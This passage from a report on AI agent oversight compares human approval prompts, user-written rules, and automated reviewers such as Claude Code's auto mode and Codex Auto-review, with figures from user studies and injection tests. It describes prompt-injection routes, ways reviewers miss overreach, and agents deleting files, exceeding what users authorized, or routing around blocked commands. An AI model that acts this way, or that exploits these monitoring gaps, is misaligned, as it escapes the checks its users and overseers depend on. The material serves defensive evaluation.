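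Failed human review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. The most common reason, in 80 reports, was that the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to make a decision. Six reports involved both problems. In one case, a user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

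Reading more carefully is sometimes useless because the prompt is uninformative. An agent may ask to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step. Approving it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains, which the prompt doesn't display. In a similar example from Willison, a malicious software package tells the agent to run a program called `fetch-model-files` before testing the code. The name suggests a harmless download, but the program sends the user's data to an attacker.

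Complicated text in a prompt can also make a simple action hard to recognize. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a user had asked to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a small script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for the result. The user had to understand several commands to approve it with any confidence. The prompt also included an option to stop asking for approval of the editing command, which can change many other files. A better prompt would have named the file and shown the old word next to the new one.

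Mistakes in review often can't be undone. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss. Where it was known whether and when users noticed the damage, most noticed at once, 10% noticed only later, and 8% never did. The cases that users never noticed mostly involved stolen passwords and keys.

These counts can't show how often approval works, because people rarely post complaints about prompts that prevented accidents. They also don't establish that excessive prompts made users turn approval off, although Zhong and colleagues draw that conclusion. The reports do show that both problems occur in practice, and that removing prompts and improving them would address mostly different failures.

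Zhong and colleagues' own remedy for opaque prompts is YoloFS, a layer of software between the agent and the user's files. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs a command without asking.
2. YoloFS keeps any changes to files in a separate holding area, so the originals stay as they were.
3. The agent sees a list of what the command changed and can undo it.
4. At the end of the session, the user sees all remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

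Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS still stops the agent before it opens a sensitive file. The prompt names the file, such as a private login key, so the user doesn't have to infer the danger from a command.

Agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the changes for part of the job, but they remained in the holding area, where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) and interrupted the user less. YoloFS only covers files, so it can't recall an email or a payment. It also depends on the user noticing any remaining damage in the final review.

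### Missing a fault with time to look

*Looks Fine to Me* showed that people find it hard to catch hidden defects when reviewing finished work at their own pace, too. Each of the study's 36 programmers completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the other two, it contained a fault that the checks did not detect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass was weak evidence that the code was correct.

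The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the study has results (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases in which they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had usually made an effort, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the required ones. The trouble lay in what they checked:

| Stage reached | Cases, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some additional check | 65 |
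| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They found and fixed the other two faults without a targeted check like this. In one task, the agent's code had to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

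The programmers mostly failed because they didn't know what to look for. Habituation to prompts can't explain these failures, since they were inspecting code and had no stream of requests to approve. The rarity of faults can't explain much either, because four of the six tasks contained one. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups are small. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the faults they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

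Programmers fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily change in a larger study. If it holds, a single success is enough to undo the caution that a failure produces. A company could try to keep its approvers alert by planting fake dangerous requests, but this result suggests it might need so many that they would become a burden.

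### Noticing that an agent has turned

People may do even worse when they have no reason to look for a fault. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people each do three realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised. A participant might have to choose the best job applicant when a hidden note in one of the CVs had skewed the agent's ranking, or answer email with an agent that leaked private information and deleted the evidence. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

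With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% of participants noticed something wrong, and 2.7% could describe the attack correctly. A small reminder next to each of the agent's replies raised the share who noticed to 20.0%. The share rose to 25.0% with an alert that appeared when the agent produced suspicious output and stopped work until the participant acknowledged it.

Li and colleagues' exact percentages may be unreliable, because their methods describe three groups of about 100 people but their results list 183, 60 and 60. Their data suggest that expertise gave no protection, but don't support their stronger claim that experts are more vulnerable than other users. Technical professionals were less likely to notice a problem in all three groups, but the differences were small (6.8% against 9.6% with the general warning). This is compatible with the advantage advanced programmers had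 in *Looks Fine to Me*, because checking the agent's code was part of the job there, while Li and colleagues' participants were concentrating on a task and trusted the agent to help with it.

The alerts worked much better for some jobs than for others. The share of participants who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% with the general warning to 40% with the alert for the agent that wrote cover letters, and from 9.8% to 50% for the agent that searched the web. It reached only 15% for the agents that planned trips and handled email. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of checking. Participants could look over a letter in moments, but they had to go through the itinerary in detail to find out whether the trip-planning agent had inflated a competitor's price.

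Many people who missed the attack despite seeing reminders or alerts trusted the agent more afterwards than before. One of them, an IT professional, said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety".

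## Fewer prompts: standing rules and automated reviewers

If people stop reading approval prompts, a company can send them fewer. It can use standing rules, which set in advance whether a class of actions is allowed, denied or sent to a person for approval, or an automated reviewer such as the one Anthropic compared with its testers. The accounts agent's policy is a set of standing rules written by a finance department. Most people who use an agent have no such department and would have to write the rules themselves.

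### Rules that users write for themselves

In August 2026, Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each participant used one of three designs:

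- **Per-action approval:** the participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** a model had judged every action beforehand. Eight ran without a prompt, and the participant decided on the other ten.
- **User-written rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories of consequence, such as spending money or opening private information.

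| Design | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The adjusted gap between the rules and automated review was 14.5 points but was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced prompts but did not reliably save time, although the saving should grow over more days because people write the rules only once.

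The rules protected people poorly because most of them only postponed the decision until a prompt, and participants usually said yes to prompts. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 overreach actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and participants explicitly approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

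Participants with rules approved 66.8% of the overreach prompts they saw, compared with 40.3% for people who were asked about every action. Some of this gap is due to selection, since anyone who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see prompts about it. But selection can't explain the overall result, because even counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 60% of the overreaching actions in this group ran, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that the system had already filtered out the bad requests, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

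Both of the actions that opened private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", and 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable for people who didn't know what the assistant would try to do, but their earlier views had limited influence once a prompt appeared. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take a particular overreach action, then wrote an "ask" rule that covered it. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

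In the test of automated review, the model flagged all seven overreach actions, but participants then approved 46% of them. If the system had blocked whatever the model flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the eleven necessary actions. Eighteen judgments are far too few to estimate a model's error rate, but the result shows how an automated reviewer can lose much of its value when a person decides whether to approve the actions it flags.

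The participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with no real money or data at risk. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, though the result was similar among those recruited before that. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so a company can't judge its rules by how satisfied its staff are with them.

Rules about consequences also require a way to identify each tool's consequences. Yan built a proxy in which a model labels each tool from its name, description and parameters. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the proxy sent uncertain cases to the user, these figures changed to 11% and 7%. The experiment with people used labels that Yan had checked by hand, so these errors did not affect it.

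### Rules that allow too much

Programmers often make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any command that runs a Python script, which is nearly the same as allowing everything, since a script can do almost anything on a computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of rule among a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI. One person had permanently allowed OpenAI's Codex to start a second copy of itself with its checks switched off.

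A useful rule is narrow and gives a definite answer, like the accounts agent's rule for payments of up to $5,000. Yan suggests that software could help people find such rules. For example, if a user keeps approving messages to the same colleague, the software could propose a rule for that colleague and ask the user to confirm it. Confirmation matters because, as Salerno and colleagues warned, repeated approvals may only show that somebody was in a hurry.

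### Predicting what a user would choose

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer some prompts for her. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this on data sharing. They asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant by deciding which personal data it could give to which tools, such as passport details to a travel service. The choices for each item were always share, share this time, refuse this time and never share.

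The prediction system combines a language model with a recommender system like those that suggest films. The language model reads the user's earlier choices and some facts about her, such as how much she values privacy. The recommender system adds the choices of people who have made similar decisions in the past.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of choices correctly. When it answered only if it was highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Accuracy was 66.9% when the system had none of a user's earlier choices and 77.7% when it had choices from one to four earlier queries.

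These figures are less impressive than they look. Participants had agreed to share the data in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test, so a program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69% of the time. The test also left out every answer that applied only "this time", although these made up more than half of all answers and are probably the hardest to predict. And the system allowed 15.2% of the sharing that participants had refused, which is a high rate if the data includes bank details.

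Even a system that learned to predict users' choices perfectly would not always protect them, because it would repeat their mistakes. When participants mistakenly thought a tool needed a piece of data, they shared it 78% of the time.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

An automated reviewer checks whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. Anthropic first offered Claude Code's auto mode as a research preview, then made it the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

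Anthropic describes the process as it worked in March 2026:

1. **Exempt actions.** Tools that can only read or search run immediately. So do edits to files in the project folder, because programmers can review and reverse these with version control. The user's own allow rules apply too, except that auto mode ignores very broad ones, such as those for any Python script.
2. **Fast filter.** A model reads every other proposed action, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It answers only "yes" or "no" to blocking the action, with instructions to block when in doubt.
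3. **Reasoning stage.** If the filter wants to block, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. It compares the action with more than 20 block rules, a short list of exceptions and the user's request.
4. **Refusal.** If the model still wants to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without evading the block.
5. **Escalation.** After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, auto mode ends the process.

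The block rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off logs and searching for passwords. The reviewer reads the user's request strictly. A request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on a project's code) doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction. Anthropic has since added hard denials for actions such as sending secrets outside the company. To take a hard-denied action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

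When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the agent's instruction replaces the user's request, so almost anything in that instruction would look authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the hand-over. It checks the sub-agent's actions again when the work comes back, in case hostile text hijacked the sub-agent, but this second check only adds a warning.

### What the reviewer doesn't see

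In the March design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations because an agent might persuade the reviewer to approve something dangerous. It also removed the results of tool calls because they are where injected instructions usually appear.

Suppose auto mode were reviewing the accounts agent when the fraudulent email from Marlow Paper arrived. The reviewer would not receive the email's hidden line, so the line couldn't influence its decision. But it would receive only the payment to an account ending in 9036, with no way to check whether the agent had found that number in the supplier register or in the email. Anthropic accepts this limitation to protect the reviewer against injection. It relies on a separate probe to scan tool results before the agent reads them and add a warning to anything suspicious.

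Anthropic also tested giving the reviewer different inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it do worse on cases of overreach, possibly because the agent's account influenced it. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

### Error rates and what they mean in use

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

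| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | Real overreach allowed, of 52 cases | Invented data theft allowed, of 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

To see what this means in practice, suppose that the reviewer examines 10,000 actions and that 10 of them are dangerous overreach. With both stages, it would correctly block

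$$10 \times (1 - 0.17) \approx 8$$

and wrongly block

$$9{,}990 \times 0.004 \approx 40.$$

Only about one block in six would stop something dangerous, even though the reviewer blocks very few harmless actions. The fast filter alone would catch nine of the ten dangerous actions but would also block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the reasoning stage avoids around 800 of these false blocks but lets through about one more dangerous action. A false block usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way and the user may never notice.

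The 17% figure is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The test also misses overreach that nobody noticed, because its cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, and the reviewer would take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

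Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made changes. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer missed 11% of dangerous actions. None of these rates can be compared with the earlier 17%, because each test used a different set of dangerous actions.

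Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is only weak evidence in favor of the reviewer, because users chose their own mode and may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm.

### A test made of unclear requests

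An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) created AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for routine maintenance of computer systems. The user's general aim was always clear, but the request could leave open which items the agent should change, how many, or how risky the change was. Machine Heart's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, lists the tasks as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing leftover files.

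The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorization. The next table combines the published rates with the totals that Machine Heart gives:

| | Unauthorized actions | Of these, allowed | Authorized actions | Of these, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt file edits | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Actions the reviewer saw | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
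| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. This weakness comes from exempting such edits from review, so a better reviewing model would not fix it. A company could partly fix it by keeping these state files outside the project folder.

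The reviewer also did badly on the actions it checked, mainly because of the kind of request. Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work and misses on overreach from real sessions. In AmPermBench, more than half of the actions were unauthorized, and Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They attribute the difference to the workload and don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. The results are also consistent because Anthropic found that its reviewer mostly fails at judging consent, and AmPermBench consists of cases where consent is unclear.

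The reviewer's decisions seem to have depended partly on how drastic an action looked. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions when the request concerned a single object and 77.6% when it covered the widest range. If a user names the exact items to change, the reviewer can check actions against them. The test dates from April, so auto mode's current rates may differ.

An explicit request can mislead the reviewer too, if the command does more than the user knows. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user told the agent to deploy a project by running a program called `tool`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also replaced the project's source code with a comment. The paper's system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. With that report, the reviewer blocked the command, and the agent safely copied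 the files itself. A decision typically took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from $0.017 to $0.019. The researchers ran auto mode with a substitute for Anthropic's reviewing model, so the actual product might have decided differently.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to harm such as fraud or stolen data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

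This is a good result for the models, but it is little evidence of how well the reviewer works. With all permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who tuned them against a newer model in auto mode might succeed more often.

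The reviewer's effect is easier to see in the results for Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.83% when it used its own automated reviewer. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, commissioned the test, which used a common browser tool and left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

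Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. He could not see how any version of auto mode would stop an attack like his `fetch-model-files` example. Anthropic's figures made him more interested in running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A researcher later reported a successful attack of a kind that the tests had not covered.

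### Approval modes in Codex

Codex instead uses a sandbox to decide what needs approval. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent starts with no network access, in a sandbox that usually confines it to the current project. By default, it works freely inside the sandbox and asks the user before doing anything outside it. Full Access mode removes the sandbox and the approval requests. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, keeps the sandbox but sends the requests to a separate reviewing agent.

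Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 agent actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user therefore answered three prompts instead of the 720 that the default mode would have produced. Like auto mode, Auto-review doesn't examine routine edits to project files, but under Auto-review the sandbox confines the commands that run without review.

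The two companies also made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the Codex reviewer reads the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. Such a reviewer could check that an account number came from the supplier register, but it might also read the attacker's email. The injection test can't show which choice is better because the agents also differed.

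Codex interrupts the agent after the reviewer refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer receives the approval but may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that the company's staff had approved. It caught 90.3% of invented cases of overreach and 99.3% of invented prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. The injection figure falls to 90.2% when the test includes deletions and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the missed actions too minor to block. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. They don't expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could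 write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox first, for instance by adding a folder that the agent may change. *Running Codex safely* describes the network rules OpenAI uses internally, which allow expected addresses, block known bad ones and require approval for unfamiliar ones.

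### Decisions that companies keep for people

Companies that use automated reviewers combine them with fixed rules and some manual approval. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed three of Anthropic's customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use deny rules to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. One of them uses auto mode for all his programming but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they are sent. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, goes back to checking each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health configured the reviewer not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected and published these accounts, so they are better evidence of how people use auto mode than of how safe it is.

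The accounts agent's policy already divides the work between fixed rules and the clerk. An automated reviewer would help most with actions that no rule covers, which would otherwise all go to her.

This division is harder to maintain when an agent works unattended. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, warns that a scheduled Claude Code job runs with every credential connected to the account, and that an automated reviewer may be approving its actions with no person present. He advises organizations to decide first whether to allow such jobs and who must approve them.

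## How much the controls stop together

A company that combines these controls needs to know how many attacks get past all of them. A plain attack success rate is a poor starting point because it combines whether the model follows a hidden instruction with whether a service carries out the resulting request. If Marlow Paper's fraudulent email leads to no payment, the policy stopped the attack only if the gateway refused the call. The model may instead have ignored the hidden instruction, or the payment service may have been down.

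### Separating the hijack from the harm

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measures the two events separately. Let $C$ be 1 if the model requests something outside its task and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be 1 if the service carries the request out. Harm is then

$$H = C \times E.$$

A control outside the model can change $E$ but not $C$. To isolate its effect, Hagverdiyev uses paired replay:

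1. A model starts a task, such as summarizing a file, and reads content that contains a hidden instruction.
2. The experiment records the model's next request and freezes the action, target and arguments.
3. It submits the request to a simulated service with a broad credential, which allows any action.
4. It resets the service and submits the identical request with a credential that covers only the task.

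If the model were run separately under each credential, it might try to delete a file under one and only read it under the other. Some of the difference between the results would then be due to chance.

The experiment ran 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments ten times each with five small open models. The table counts the valid decisions the models made after reading the attack.

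| Model | Decisions | Requests outside the task | Carried out, broad credential | Carried out, narrow credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 | 0 |
| All | 6,374 | 2,054 | 1,649 | 0 |

Even with the broad credential, 405 of the 2,054 requests failed, for example because the model named something that didn't exist. An ordinary test of the narrow credential could have counted these failures as successful blocks.

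The zeros follow from the design, because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct permissions for every task and counted a request as a hijack only if it fell outside them. Working out those permissions is the hard part in practice. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, even the classifier that blocked the fewest tasks denied 11% of them something they needed. A narrow credential also can't stop misuse within the task, as when an agent in an earlier pilot paid a legitimate bill twice.

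The narrow credential blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests that the models made after reading an attack. When it blocked a request, the model had one more turn, and in 86% of cases the model took a permitted action or stopped. The experiment didn't check whether the model finished the user's task, but a small test of Llama 3.2 3B on six AgentDojo tasks did. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad credential and in none with the narrow one. Under attack, the agent completed the user's task in five runs with the broad credential and six with the narrow one. Without an attack, it completed the task in nine of 24 runs with either credential. Because the agent failed most runs even without an attack, the test provides little evidence about how much the narrow credential interferes with users' tasks.

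Hagverdiyev also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. Neither made a valid request outside its task after reading an attack, so the narrow credential had nothing to block. A control can look useless in a test because the attacks are too weak to mislead the model.

Hossain and colleagues similarly compared attacked runs with and without their monitor as an automatic gate. Their Llama agent proposed an unsafe action in 58 of 120 runs either way, because both versions replayed the same run up to the first critical step. The gate prevented most of the harm, but the agent was just as easy to hijack and could still do harm if it had a route around the gate.

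### Blocked attacks and lost work

A control that stops an agent from working will also stop most attacks, so a test has to measure both whether attacks succeed and whether the agent can still do its work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured both for six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so differences in their results came from the surrounding software, known as the harness.

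Zhu and colleagues prepared 23 coding tasks and planted misleading material in each. In one task, the agent has to repair a job scheduler, and the maintenance documents falsely present emptying the job queue as a necessary step. Separate automatic checks test whether the agent did the legitimate work and whether the attack took effect. Where a product allowed it, they ran each task ten times with a security mechanism off and ten times with it on. They ran 2,500 trials in total.

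| Mechanism | Attack checks met, off | Attack checks met, on | Task checks met, off | Task checks met, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval requests, answered by a model | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
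| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Injection filter (gptme only) | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |

Network isolation kept the agents from completing some tasks because those tasks needed the network. In one, the agent had to install a package, and the installation also sent data to the attacker. Blocking the connection stopped both the installation and the data leak. The denylist improved the agents' work because some attacks damaged the result, for example by copying a secret key into a report.

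The effects differed widely between products, which the averages don't show. Limits on file locations cut the share of attack checks that succeeded from 100% to zero in Codex CLI, but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code. Treating a project as untrusted reduced completed work only in Gemini CLI, which refused to start. The other four products that Zhu and colleagues could compare finished all their work.

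The effect of approval requests also varied by product, although the same model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered them for all six. With approval on, 81.7% of attack checks still succeeded in Codex CLI, compared with none in Qwen Code. But Qwen Code's share of completed task checks fell from 94.6% to 50.0%. The products presumably differ in which actions they send for approval. No person took part, so these figures don't measure how well people review requests.

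Some agents worked around a block. For example, a command allowlist stopped Qwen Code from running an unauthorized checking program, so the agent ran the program through Python, which the list allowed. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without that program, so the workaround was unnecessary.

These results can't be used to rank the mechanisms or to show how much two of them would stop together, because each was tested on its own two to four tasks with its own attacks. The results also come from a single model.

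A control has to be switched on before it can help. Zhu and colleagues looked for ten mechanisms in each of 40 coding agents and confirmed 205 cases in which an agent had one. In 109 of these, the user has to turn the mechanism on. In their sandbox tests, Davidovich and colleagues discard and replace any attempt in which a restriction isn't working before the agent starts, so that a broken sandbox can't affect the agent's score.

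### One hundred fraudulent payments

Suppose injected instructions lead the accounts agent to request 100 fraudulent payments. The numbers below for the automatic controls are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The clerk's two catch rates come from experiments with people.

| Control | Assumed effect | Payments left |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated identity | Stops none: the token is valid and the clerk may pay invoices | 100 |
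| Network allowlist | Stops none: the agent may contact the payment service | 100 |
| Policy check | Stops 80, such as those to accounts outside the supplier register | 20 |
| Just-in-time access | Stops 10, such as those for invoices outside the clerk's task | 10 |
| Clerk who catches 13.6% | Stops 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Clerk who catches 75.8% | Stops 7.6 | 2.4 |

The calculation also assumes that the clerk has to approve every remaining payment. If she sees only those above $5,000, the smaller ones go through without her approval.

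On these assumptions, the more careful clerk reduces the loss from 8.6 payments to 2.4. That seems a strong argument for better approval screens, provided she catches the last ten payments as often as she would catch fraudulent payments in general.

### Why the catch rates don't multiply

The share of attacks that gets past the policy, just-in-time access and the clerk is

$$P(\text{policy misses}) \times P(\text{limits miss} \mid \text{policy missed}) \times P(\text{clerk misses} \mid \text{both missed}).$$

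The vertical bar means "given that". The calculation above used the clerk's average rate for the last factor. But the policy and the limits have already removed payments with the wrong account or no matching invoice, so the payments that remain probably look more ordinary than the ones removed.

To see how much this could matter, suppose that 80 of the 100 payments are crude and 20 look ordinary. The clerk catches 90% of the crude ones and 19% of the ordinary ones. Her average over all 100 is

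$$\frac{80 \times 0.90 + 20 \times 0.19}{100} = 75.8\%,$$

the same as before. If the policy stops the 80 crude payments and just-in-time access stops half the others, she faces ten ordinary-looking payments and misses 8.1 of them, compared with the 2.4 that multiplication predicted. The clerk is just as good on average, but her skill is mostly in catching payments that a machine has already stopped. An average alone can't even rule out the extremes: with a catch rate of either 13.6% or 75.8%, she could miss all of the last ten payments or none.

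Several experiments suggest that the remaining attacks tend to look ordinary. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine tested on 212 attacks that misuse tools the user's task requires. The engine blocked 64.6% of them, compared with 32.4% for a simple list of allowed tools. Of the attacks that got past the engine, 84% were "semantic", meaning the harm usually lay in what the agent wrote, such as a message or the contents of a file. A clerk who sees only a permitted tool and a familiar recipient would have little reason to refuse.

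People and software can also have trouble with the same requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study, both the monitor and the participants missed a larger share of violations that depended on earlier steps than of violations visible in the request itself. Even with the ledger screen, participants approved 22 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps (27.5%) and 7 of 40 visible ones (17.5%).

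Anthropic provides the most direct measurement, since its testers and its automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers approved 910 and the reviewer allowed 116. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both have missed about

$$1{,}053 \times \frac{910}{1{,}053} \times \frac{116}{1{,}053} \approx 100$$

commands. They both missed 110. The overlap is modest, but the testers refused so few commands that it could hardly have been larger.

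The early controls may also make the clerk less alert. If the 100 fraudulent payments arrive among 900 genuine ones, one request in ten is fraudulent. After the policy and the limits remove 90 of the frauds, she sees ten among 910 requests, or one in 91. If people become less careful when bad requests are rare, each improvement to the earlier controls lowers her catch rate.

Controls work better together when they cover different routes. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tests a combined defence for coding agents against 74 attacks. An allowlist of paths, programs and network addresses blocked only eight of them. A broker that checks the agent's requests let 12 through, including all ten that bypassed it and two data leaks. The full system, which includes a sandbox, let only two succeed, but it also sent 14 attacks to a person for review. If that person approved them as often as Anthropic's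 testers approved dangerous commands, about 12 would go ahead, raising the number of successful attacks from two to about 14.

A company can measure how much its controls overlap by sending the same attacks to every control and recording each verdict, even when an earlier control has already stopped the attack. It should then test its staff on the requests that the automatic controls miss, mixed with a realistic number of harmless ones.

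### Three catch rates for people

Three experiments produced very different answers to how often people refuse a bad request:

| Experiment | Bad requests | Share refused | What participants were doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a session | 13.6% | Coding work, as paid testers |
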